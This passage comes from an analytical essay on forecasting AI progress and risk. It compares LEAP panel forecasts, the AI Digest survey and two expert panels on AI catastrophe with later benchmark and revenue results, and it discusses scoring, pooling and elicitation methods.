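The organisers defended the format by saying that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so a direct question would have no agreed answer to score. They also said the mistake had little effect on the report's conclusions, because several pieces of evidence supported each of its five main findings. Both points are fair, but the organisers could also have asked for each expert's own probability and scored only the prediction of the vote.

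### Are these methods better than simply asking?

The best argument for reciprocal scoring is that it removes an incentive to understate the risk of catastrophe. Suppose an expert believes there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2030, and the organisers promise a bonus in 2031 for an accurate forecast. The expert can collect the money only if there was no catastrophe, so the most profitable answer is 0%. Reciprocal scoring avoids this problem by paying before the deadline. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends it for such questions as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores. There is also some evidence that related methods help with rare events. Lehmann cites a study by Atanasov and colleagues in which scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts improved their estimates of unlikely events about as much as scoring them against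 the outcomes did.

Paying for agreement can also make answers worse. In an experiment that Lehmann describes, Gao and colleagues paid people for matching each other's reports in a repeated game. The players soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more than true ones, while people paid a fixed fee were more honest. The result may not apply to difficult forecasts by anonymous teams, because players in that game could collude easily and report the truth without effort. But after reviewing the experiments on all these methods, Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too limited to recommend any of them for practical use.

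AI experts who volunteer for a long study may already be working hard, so a prize for matching the other panel would add little effort and might still distort their answers. Organisers could test this by offering the prize to a random half of a panel and paying the rest a flat fee. They could also ask each expert for their own estimate and a prediction of the other panel's median, and pay a bonus only for the accuracy of the prediction. A gap between the two answers would show which experts think the other panel's median will be wrong, a disagreement that reciprocal scoring otherwise rewards them for hiding.

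## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and its first outcomes

Most of the early questions in LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey, are resolved using outside data such as benchmark scores and employment figures. The survey began only in June 2025, but AI has advanced so quickly since then that some of the panel's forecasts for 2027 already look far too low. We can therefore compare several groups' answers with one another and then with the results.

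### Who answers the questions

Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts, of whom 119 work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry and 68 are economists. They wanted the people policymakers would be most likely to consult, so they invited heavily cited researchers, staff of leading AI companies and researchers at well-known think tanks. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites estimates of AI catastrophe from a ninth wave.

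People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the experts invited to the panel but 28% of the respondents, while staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of the respondents. When Murphy and colleagues gave the first group less weight and the second more, the results hardly changed. This suggests that those two imbalances had little effect, but weighting can't correct for differences in interest in AI that don't appear on a CV.

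When a question asks for a quantity, respondents give their 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. The organisers score each quantile with a rule that usually penalises errors in one direction more than the other. If the result is 10 points above somebody's 75% quantile, the penalty is 7.5, and if it is 10 points below, the penalty is 2.5. These penalties are reversed for the 25% quantile and equal in both directions for the median. Unlike the squared-distance measure in the 2021 experiment on reciprocal scoring, this rule gives nobody a reason to narrow their range.

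### Half uncertainty and half disagreement

A pooled forecast can be wide because each expert is unsure or because the experts disagree. To separate the two, Murphy and colleagues fit a curve to each person's quantiles, average the curves and apply a standard formula:

total variance = average of each person's variance + variance of the people's means.

Suppose one expert expects a benchmark score of 40% and another expects 60%, both with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each forecast has a variance of 10² = 100, so the average variance is 100. Each mean is 10 points from the midpoint of 50%, so the variance between the means is also 100. The total variance is 200, half from the experts' own uncertainty and half from their disagreement, and the pooled standard deviation is about 14 points.

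LEAP's experts are almost exactly like this pair. Across all the questions that let experts express uncertainty, 49% of the variation came from individuals' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement among them. With that split, a typical expert's range would be about 30% narrower than the panel's.

A large share for disagreement may only mean that people are very sure of themselves. If both experts in the example had a standard deviation of 5 points, disagreement would account for 80% of the variation, even though their means would be no further apart. Something like this happened when LEAP asked what share of American ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide in 2030. Disagreement accounted for 66% of the variation among the public and 47% among the experts. But the middle half of the public's medians ran from 5% to 29%, narrower than the experts' 10% to 40%. Disagreement made up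 more of the public's variation because the typical member gave a personal range of only 5% to 20%, compared with 8% to 35% for the typical expert.

Neither percentage measures calibration. If the benchmark score in the example turned out to be 90%, the two experts would be wrong by five and three standard deviations, but the variance would still divide equally.

### Agreement between the groups

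Murphy and colleagues compared the four kinds of expert in pairs on 68 forecasts about AI progress, for a total of 408 comparisons. Only 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Economists were not noticeably more sceptical than AI company employees. Each group was small, so the tests could have missed modest differences, but a second panel of economists would probably have given about the same medians as a first panel of computer scientists.

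The superforecasters also seem closer to the experts than the public does, but by less than significance tests make it look. The superforecasters' forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69% of cases, and the public's were in only 9%. Much of that contrast comes from sample size, since a difference that is significant with 1,400 people may not be with 60. On a measure that doesn't depend on sample size, the two groups look more alike. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen expert predicts faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time, and faster progress than a randomly chosen superforecaster about 55% of the time.

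The two groups' medians were far apart on some questions. Experts expected driverless cars to provide 20% of ride-hailing trips in 2030, while superforecasters expected 8%. Superforecasters were more optimistic about medicine, expecting AI-discovered drugs to account for 45% of sales of newly approved drugs by 2040, compared with the experts' 25%.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, is a set of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days to solve. LEAP's organisers first asked panellists about it in summer 2025 and told them that the best AI score was 19%. The table gives each group's median answer for the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. Superforecasters gave similar forecasts to the experts.

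| Best score by the end of | Experts | Public | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 23%, 31%, 41% | 20%, 27%, 35% | 40.7% |
| 2027 | 38%, 55%, 70% | 28%, 38%, 50% | at least 94% |
| 2030 | 52%, 75%, 93% | 36%, 50%, 65% | at least 94% |

For 2025, the experts' median was about ten points too low, but the result fell just inside their range, whose upper end was 41.3%. Calibrated forecasters should see a result above their 75% quantile one time in four, so even the public's miss is only weak evidence of a problem. But under the scoring rule, someone who had given the experts' three numbers would have a total penalty of about 9, compared with about 16 for the public's numbers.

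The forecast for 2027 was much worse. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, reports that AI had reached 94% by September 2026. The question asks for the best score achieved by the deadline, so the result for 2027 can't be lower unless the organisers find that a model had trained on the problems. A smooth curve through the median expert's quantiles gives a score that high only about a 1% chance. A rough reconstruction of the pooled distribution gives it about 5%. The pooled forecast was less wrong because it also included the disagreement between experts, and so counted the few optimists.

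A score of 94% is only just above the experts' 75% quantile for 2030, so it would have been unremarkable that year, but it came more than four years early.

### Coding problems and longer tasks

In late 2025 LEAP asked about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

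A reader of that post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the four best earlier models had solved one each, or three different problems in total. With so few problems, luck can change the score considerably. A model that solves a fifth of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in six. But Todd puts the best score by the end of 2025 at 53%, which is eight problems if that was also out of 15. The same model would do that well less than one time in 200. Even 53% is below the 60% or more that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected by 2030, so the result was well above the median forecast but not above every forecast.

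METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete four times in five, was 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026. That was close to the experts' and superforecasters' medians for the end of the year and already above the public's median of 3 hours. Todd had predicted about 6 hours (range roughly 5 to 9), and in October he considered that on track.

The three groups nearly agreed about 2026 but disagreed widely about what would follow. The public's median forecast for when the horizon would reach 8 hours was 2037, the experts' was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2028. The horizon must double about every seven months to rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to the experts' median of 3.4 hours by the end of the year. At that rate it would reach 8 hours in autumn 2027. The experts' two medians together therefore imply that the doubling time will jump to more than two years.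 Some experts may have expected such a slowdown, but comparing their 2026 forecast with the superforecasters' would not have revealed it.

### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem. Each expert gave a single probability for each deadline, so the columns below show how answers varied across experts, not how uncertain any one expert was.

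| Deadline | Lowest quarter, at most | Median | Highest quarter, at least | Highest tenth, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% | 45% |
| End of 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 65% |
| End of 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% | 95% |

Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. A straight line between the last two medians reaches 50% in about 2038. AI researchers gave a much later date, 2054, in the December 2024 survey, but LEAP's question also counted AI assistance. AI has since solved two of the problems. Todd reports that it solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and djbinder recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that it solved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

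The 2027 question could still resolve as "no" under its criteria, though a "yes" may seem obvious. A "yes" requires credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the problems, either that AI has found a solution or that people who found one testify to substantial help from AI. The AI's contribution counts as substantial only if at least three of five mathematicians also agree that it is original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI. If Clay has reported nothing by the deadline, the answer is "no".

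Clay waits at least two years after a solution is published before awarding a prize, and the only prize it has awarded took more than seven years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), many of those who gave low probabilities thought this delay made the 2027 and 2030 deadlines almost impossible to meet. But the criteria require a report that somebody has found a solution, which Clay could make without awarding a prize. For the same mathematical solution, an expert who gave 10% for 2027 will have a Brier score of 0.81 if Clay reports it in time and 0.01 if it doesn't.

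A probability of 10% could therefore reflect very different views of AI. One expert might have given AI a 50% chance of finding a solution by the end of 2027 and Clay a 20% chance of confirming it in time. Another might have given AI only a 10% chance but been certain that Clay would confirm any solution in time. Only the second expert would have badly misjudged AI. Todd, who estimated 7%, admits that he misjudged the mathematics. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

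In their written reasons, many of those who gave high probabilities cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and would do so within 18 months. Some sceptics dismissed such announcements, and one cited the president of the Clay institute, who had said in June that AI was "very far away" from contributing. OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes 20 months after the DeepMind claim, so the optimists were right about the problem and nearly right about the date, although they had relied on a company's boast.

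### Work hours, revenue and old baselines

Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. The organisers had given panellists a starting figure of 2% for late 2024, but a later version of the same study gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the figures are comparable, the forecast was too low because the starting figure was too low. The panel would then have overestimated growth, expecting the share of work to double when it rose by only about 40%.

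Every group saw the same 2%, so the error was shared. It came from the questionnaire, as did the one in Livermore's earthquake study.

Forecasts of company revenue were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd puts that figure at $100 billion by July. His own median forecast of $225 billion may be too high, though he expects the result to fall within his range.

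### The AI Digest survey

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, asked its readers and followers to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI analysed the answers of the 421 participants. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, far sooner than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did.

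The starting scores below include results for OpenAI's o3 model where available. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 represents a human expert's standard.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
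| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Epoch AI calls the forecasts basically right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath and fairly close for SWE-bench and OSWorld. Its verdict on OSWorld now seems generous, since it was based on a result of 66.3% that Epoch AI later revised upwards. Some respondents had thought companies would be reluctant to publish high Cybench scores because such scores would suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks.

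The same people did worse on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. An old baseline again explains part of the error. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and Epoch AI calculates that a better figure was $6.4 billion. Tripling that, at the high end of the growth rates respondents mentioned, gives only $19.2 billion, so most of the error remains.

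They also overestimated public concern. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. Epoch AI treats the 30% forecast as an underestimate. This one result is weak evidence for that, since events with a 30% chance happen fairly often, but respondents' reasons suggest that they underestimated how far AI could help people without specialist training.

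### Horizon, selection or the questions

The AI Digest forecasters' one-year horizon can't fully explain why they were more accurate than LEAP's experts. A short horizon should make forecasting easier, and LEAP's own results fit this, since the experts' median for FrontierMath was about 10 points too low for 2025 and is at least 39 points too low for 2027. But the experts forecast the 2025 score only about half a year ahead, and their median of 31% was still further from the actual score than the AI Digest's 40%. On LiveCodeBench Pro, actual scores passed the LEAP experts' forecast within weeks.

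Selection could also explain the AI Digest survey's success, since people who follow a newsletter about AI tend to expect fast progress, and progress happened to be fast during this period. But respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them sooner. If short timelines explained the survey's success, the second group should have been more accurate.

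Different starting scores explain much of the difference between the two groups' FrontierMath forecasts. LEAP's experts saw a score of 19%, from Epoch AI's own tests, and expected a rise of 12 points in about six months. AI Digest respondents who knew of o3's 24% and gave the median forecast of 40% expected a rise of 16 points in about a year. LEAP's experts therefore started from a lower score but did not expect slower progress. An organiser who compared only the two medians would conclude that AI Digest's readers had more faith in AI.

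The type of question also seems to matter. Benchmarks have clear past scores that forecasters can extrapolate from, while revenue and public opinion depend on how millions of people behave. Even on benchmarks, people can extrapolate wrongly. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated that progress is steadier on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Forecasters who add the same number of points each year will predict too little progress until the score nears its ceiling.

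Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and that experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. He finds that the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic, and suggests that events they expected within six months have usually taken six to 18 months. The evidence that most forecasters underestimated AI is strong, but the ranking is less certain. Todd chose the questions for an article arguing that people underestimate AI, and better models would raise most of the scores together. He also notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now.

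### Asking the same people again

In LEAP's first wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. The institute repeated the question in spring 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

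The same people answered twice, so the change can't be due to newcomers. But the 264 are only about two thirds of the experts and superforecasters who took part in the first three waves, and people who left the panel could have changed their minds differently.

Individual answers moved much more than the averages. Fifteen per cent of participants raised their answer by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. Both groups had seen the same nine months of rapid progress. Some of those who lowered their answers may have drawn the opposite conclusion from it, and others may not have had a settled opinion. A panel of new participants would have shown only the small rise in the average. To measure how much of the movement was noise, the organisers would need to ask some people again after a week or two, before news could change their views.

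The organisers also cannot score answers to this question, because Murphy and colleagues decided that it was too subjective to resolve. The repeat therefore measures how stable people's opinions are, not how accurate they are.

The median AGI dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters come from the same spring wave. LEAP's first three waves didn't include a question about AGI, so we can't tell whether the previous winter's surprises changed anyone's AGI forecast. Those surprises are some reason to suspect that the medians are too late, if the people who underestimated benchmark progress also underestimated progress toward AGI. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level machines before 2030 also gave higher benchmark forecasts, but their forecasts for 2025 were no more accurate than everyone else's.

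## Two panels on AI catastrophe that defined it differently

Two groups of experts have given very different answers about the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, its 272 experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results on current trends, and the highest figure was 21.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth wave of LEAP, in which the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. But the organisers of the two panels defined catastrophe so differently that much of the gap could come from the definitions.

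### The two questions

| | Delphi study | LEAP, wave 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm of another kind | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years |
| Cause | Each of 24 AI risks separately | AI in general |
| Deadline | September 2030 | 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
| Condition | No new AI safeguards, or pragmatic ones | Slow or rapid AI progress by 2030 |
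| Dates | September to November 2025 | 19 May to 10 June 2026 |
| Experts | 34 to 163 for each risk | LEAP's standing panel |
| Pooled figure | Mean | Median |

The Delphi experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The organisers defined each level for ten kinds of harm, including damage to democracy and privacy. LEAP's threshold for catastrophe is about 800 million deaths, which is 800 times the Delphi study's threshold for deaths. An AI-assisted dictatorship that spread across the world without killing many people would count as catastrophic in the Delphi study but not in LEAP.

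The Delphi thresholds don't match one another very well either. If $100 billion is taken literally as equivalent to a million deaths, a life is worth $100,000. The organisers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but people who tested the survey thought that was too low, and some risks already cause more damage than that each year. Raising it left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic".

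### How much the definitions explain

LEAP's experts also forecast a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it did happen, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Someone who held both views would give it about a 16% chance (0.62 × 0.25) of happening by 2031.

For the larger catastrophe, the Forecasting Research Institute also quotes an expert estimate of 0.3% by 2030 that is not tied to a particular scenario. Changing the definition therefore raises the LEAP experts' estimate about 50-fold, while the Delphi panel's 21.5% is about 70 times their 0.3%.

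Definitions probably explain less of the gap than this suggests, because 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than a million. LEAP's forecasters most often expected the smaller disaster to come from cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, and many such events would kill hundreds of people and cost well under $100 billion. If only a third of the 16% came from events big enough for the Delphi study, LEAP's figure would be about 5%. The change of definition would then explain a 17-fold difference, leaving a fourfold difference unexplained. LEAP's deadline is also about a year later than the Delphi study's.

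Other differences in the definitions work in the opposite direction. The Delphi study counted harms to rights and democracy, which LEAP's question about the smaller disaster left out. It also covered harm over five years, and at least one expert seems to have thought in terms of accumulated losses. That expert doubted that pragmatic safeguards could keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year. At that rate, losses would reach $100 billion over five years without any single disaster.

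LEAP's cybercrime forecasts show how easily ordinary losses could pass the threshold. Even with slow AI progress, the median expert expected losses reported to the FBI to rise from $25 billion in 2026 to $46 billion in 2031. Filling in the years between gives a total of about $170 billion for 2026 to 2030. If AI caused 60% of that, cybercrime would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study.

Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. This argument is more persuasive if the experts took "catastrophe" to mean a million deaths than if they took it to mean the cumulative cost of fraud.

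The pooling rule could explain some of the remaining gap, because a few high answers raise a mean much more than a median, as they did in Livermore's earthquake study. The Delphi experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, so their medians may well be lower than their means. The organisers have published the data, so this is easy to check.

We can't separate other parts using the published answers. Each Delphi expert gave one distribution covering all ten kinds of harm, so we can't extract a probability for deaths alone. The organisers also didn't say how fast AI would progress. If the Delphi experts were all imagining rapid progress, we should compare their 21.5% with LEAP's 1% instead of its 0.3%. LEAP specified the speed of progress but not the safeguards. In the Delphi study, the highest figure fell from 21.5% to 12% with pragmatic safeguards.

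An earlier panel gives some indirect evidence that definitions matter a lot. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used the same 10%-of-humanity threshold as LEAP in 2022, and its AI experts gave a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, close to LEAP's 0.3%. But for 2050 they gave 5%, compared with 2% in LEAP. The same institute ran both projects, so the panels may also have had similar members.

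### Can the 24 risks be added together?

Eighteen risks with a 10% chance each add up to 180%, so simple addition can't give the chance of at least one catastrophe. If the risks were independent, that chance would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%.

If all 18 outcomes were different names for the same disaster, the overall probability would be only 10%. Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer a high overall probability from the separate figures, because they didn't ask the panel for one and the outcomes are probably correlated.

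Some of the overlap comes from the list itself. Suppose competition leads a company to release a model too early, regulators fail to stop it, and terrorists use it to make a biological weapon. The same disaster could count under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities and weapons. The organisers chose the list partly because its categories were supposed to be distinct, but they accept that an AI system used to help make a biological weapon could belong in two of them.

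The finding that all 24 risks kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with pragmatic safeguards also needs careful interpretation, because one of the 24 was harm to AI systems themselves, which the severity scale didn't cover. The organisers told experts to adapt the column on human rights, and several experts said their ratings reflected confusion about the question.

LEAP avoided double counting by asking about AI catastrophe as a whole. It also asked about catastrophe from any cause. With rapid AI progress, the median forecasts for 2100 were 10% for catastrophe from AI and 15% for catastrophe from any cause. Attributing catastrophes to AI was still a problem, because some forecasters thought AI was becoming involved in nearly every route to catastrophe and others thought many routes didn't need it.

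### Three rounds with feedback

In the second and third rounds, the Delphi experts saw anonymous comments and charts of the panel's earlier answers. The paper gives no round-by-round figures for severity, so readers can't tell how much the experts changed their answers or in which direction.

Convergence would be weak evidence in any case. For example, five experts who began with 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 38% would converge if they each saw the mean of 15% and moved halfway towards it.

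| | Lowest | | Middle | | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 38% | 15% |
| Second round | 8.5% | 10% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 26.5% | 15% |

The range has halved, but the mean is exactly as accurate as before, so the closer agreement adds no support for 15%.

The same problem affects the paper's confidence intervals. For dangerous capabilities, the interval around the mean of 21.5% runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. The analysts calculated it by repeatedly resampling the experts, which treats their answers as independent. If feedback had moved every expert halfway towards the mean, the interval would be half as wide, even with no new evidence about AI.

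The feedback could also spread errors. In the third round, for example, experts saw an AI-generated summary of a dozen comments about AI pursuing its own goals, although 125 people had claimed expertise in that risk. A mistake in the summary could have influenced everyone who read it. The survey also filled in people's earlier answers to save time, so an expert who clicked straight through would appear to have reconsidered and kept the same opinion.

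Drop-out matters less here. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. Even if the published 21.5% came only from those who finished, and everyone who left would have said 0%, the mean would still be about 17%. Drop-out can't explain a 70-fold gap, though it could change the order of risks with similar scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mentions a version of the Delphi method supported by AI models, which might shorten the process and reduce drop-out.

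### Experts who chose their own subjects

Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. They then decided which of the 24 risks they knew about and rated the severity of only those. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

Comparing two risks therefore also means comparing two groups of people. Someone who specialises in AI misalignment may have chosen the subject because it seemed dangerous, and will then help decide how dangerous the panel thinks it is. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

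The bias may not be the same for every risk. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, overreliance on AI came eighth, but only 20th in the severity ratings. So the people who claimed to know about overreliance may have been less worried than the rest of the panel. The two questions measure different things, though. A fairer test would be to have every expert rate the severity of a few randomly chosen risks.

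Recruitment could have raised all the ratings. The organisers tracked 826 invitations, which brought in 163 experts. They also recruited through professional networks and a public form where people could nominate themselves. MIT's summary for the public, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says that 18 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability. The paper more carefully describes the figures as a summary of expert belief.

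### Belief and plausibility

A probability doesn't show how much evidence an expert has. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Lohn, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses the answers to calculate belief, which is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and plausibility, which is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it.

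Suppose you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. Your belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because you know of only one star. The plausibility of a star is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might all have stars. If you assume that stars are as common on the unseen sides as on the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

For AI risk, Lohn describes each expert's view with three numbers that add up to 1: evidence for catastrophe (*C*), evidence against it (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). Then

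belief = *C*, plausibility = *C* + *I*, probability = *C* / (*C* + *N*).

Two experts with the numbers (0.25, 0.75, 0) and (0.001, 0.003, 0.996) give the same probability, 25%. But the first thinks the evidence is mostly against catastrophe, while the second has hardly any evidence, so their plausibilities are 25% and 99.7%.

Suppose two experts put the chance of catastrophe at 15% and 20%, and an analyst considers each of them 30% reliable. The analyst multiplies each expert's probabilities for and against catastrophe by 0.3 and assigns the remaining 0.7 to ignorance.

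| | For | Against | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.045 | 0.255 | 0.7 |
| Second expert | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.7 |

The combined evidence for catastrophe includes the cases where both experts have evidence for it and those where one does and the other is ignorant:

0.045 × 0.06 + 0.045 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.076.

The same calculation gives 0.408 for the evidence against. Yager's rule, a common method, treats everything else, including conflict between the experts, as ignorance. This gives a belief of 7.6% and a plausibility of 59%.

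The combined belief is higher than either expert's own. That is reasonable if they had separate evidence, but if they had read the same papers, the analyst has counted those papers twice. In that case, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling instead, which gives 5.2%.

The results also depend heavily on how the analyst interprets the original probabilities. Without the 30% discount, treating the remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance gives a belief of 32% and a plausibility of 100%. Treating them as evidence of safety gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32% under Yager's rule. Asking the experts directly would remove this guesswork, but they would still have to put numbers on their own ignorance.

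The best reason to keep probabilities is that organisers can score them once the outcome is known. A belief of 2% with a plausibility of 92% is compatible with either outcome, so we would learn little about the expert from the result. Decision-makers comparing the cost of a safeguard with the harm it would prevent also need a probability, or must choose a point between belief and plausibility. Lohn accepts that people have had more practice with probabilities and that the rules for combining evidence can produce paradoxes.

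Lohn wants organisers to keep asking for probabilities and to add the other two questions. This seems worth trying, since it takes little extra effort and could show whether LEAP's low figures come from strong evidence against catastrophe or just a lack of evidence for it.

### Crossing the wording between the panels

A second-panel study could separate the effect of the definition's wording from the effect of who was on each panel. Organisers would invite people from both panels and randomly give half of each panel the Delphi definition and the other half LEAP's. The table shows three possible sets of results.

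| Panel and wording | Only wording matters | Only the panel matters | Both matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi experts, Delphi wording | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Delphi experts, LEAP wording | 0.3% | 20% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, Delphi wording | 20% | 0.3% | 3% |
| LEAP experts, LEAP wording | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The first and last rows resemble what the two studies have already found and are the same in every column, so only the two middle rows can show which explanation is right.

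Everything else would have to be the same for all four groups. They would answer in the same weeks, with the same deadline and the same assumptions about AI progress and safeguards. Each person would give one probability for AI as a whole, without choosing a speciality or seeing anyone else's answer. The organisers would exclude anyone who had served on both panels, and would publish means and medians.

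The existing panels are large enough to test whether wording affects the answers. The Delphi study still had 214 people at the end, and LEAP recruited 339 experts, so the organisers could split either panel into two groups of at least 100 and give each group a different wording. If experts' answers typically differ from the middle of their group by a factor of ten, groups of 100 would be enough to detect a wording effect larger than a factor of about two.

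If the wording turned out to matter, organisers could look for the part responsible by asking separately about a million deaths, a single event costing $100 billion, $100 billion of losses spread over five years, and the worldwide collapse of democracy. They could try the questions on AI models first, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) does by asking the same set of models about several levels of severity. Models might not react to wording as people do, so this could help improve the questions but couldn't replace the experts.

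After their first answer, participants could also answer the other panel's version of the question. Anyone who rated 10% of humanity dying within five years as more likely than a million people dying in that time would have misread a question or made a mistake, and the organisers could ask them which.

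## Human and AI-model panels on AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cybersecurity researchers have studied a much narrower question than whether AI will cause a catastrophe. They have asked how much more likely a criminal is to complete one step of an attack with help from AI. In a study published in March 2025, two small groups of experts gave very different answers. Other researchers have since put the same questions to panels made up only of AI models.

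### Two groups in one workshop

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, describe a two-hour online workshop about a criminal gang that attacks a large American company. The scenario had six parts, from the number of such gangs to the cost of the damage, but the workshop covered only whether the gang succeeds in producing and installing its malicious software. Professional forecasters in another study had put the chance of this at 25% without AI, and the workshop's experts estimated how much an AI model would raise it.

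The gang's chance depends on how good the AI model is. Murray and colleagues measured this with Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles from competitions, which records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. They chose five puzzles that took from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours. For each, they asked what the gang's chance would be if that were the hardest puzzle the AI could solve.

Of the twenty experts invited, eleven accepted and nine attended. They came from think tanks, universities, companies and government bodies. The organisers split them into Groups A and B, separating colleagues and including people from the public and private sectors in each group. For each puzzle, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read about it and write an estimate, five minutes to discuss the estimates within their group, and two and a half minutes to revise their own. Two experts had to leave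 halfway through, and the organisers later discarded the answers of two more who had misread the question. The results for the last three puzzles therefore come from three people in Group A and two in Group B.

| Fastest human time on the hardest puzzle AI can solve | Group A's mean | Group B's mean | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 14 |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 9 |
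| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 25 |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 34 |

The average gap is 16.6 percentage points, but most of it comes from the two hardest puzzles. At the time, the best models could reliably solve only puzzles that took people about half an hour or less. By the end of 2025, the top score on Cybench was 82%, so the bottom of the table now matters most.

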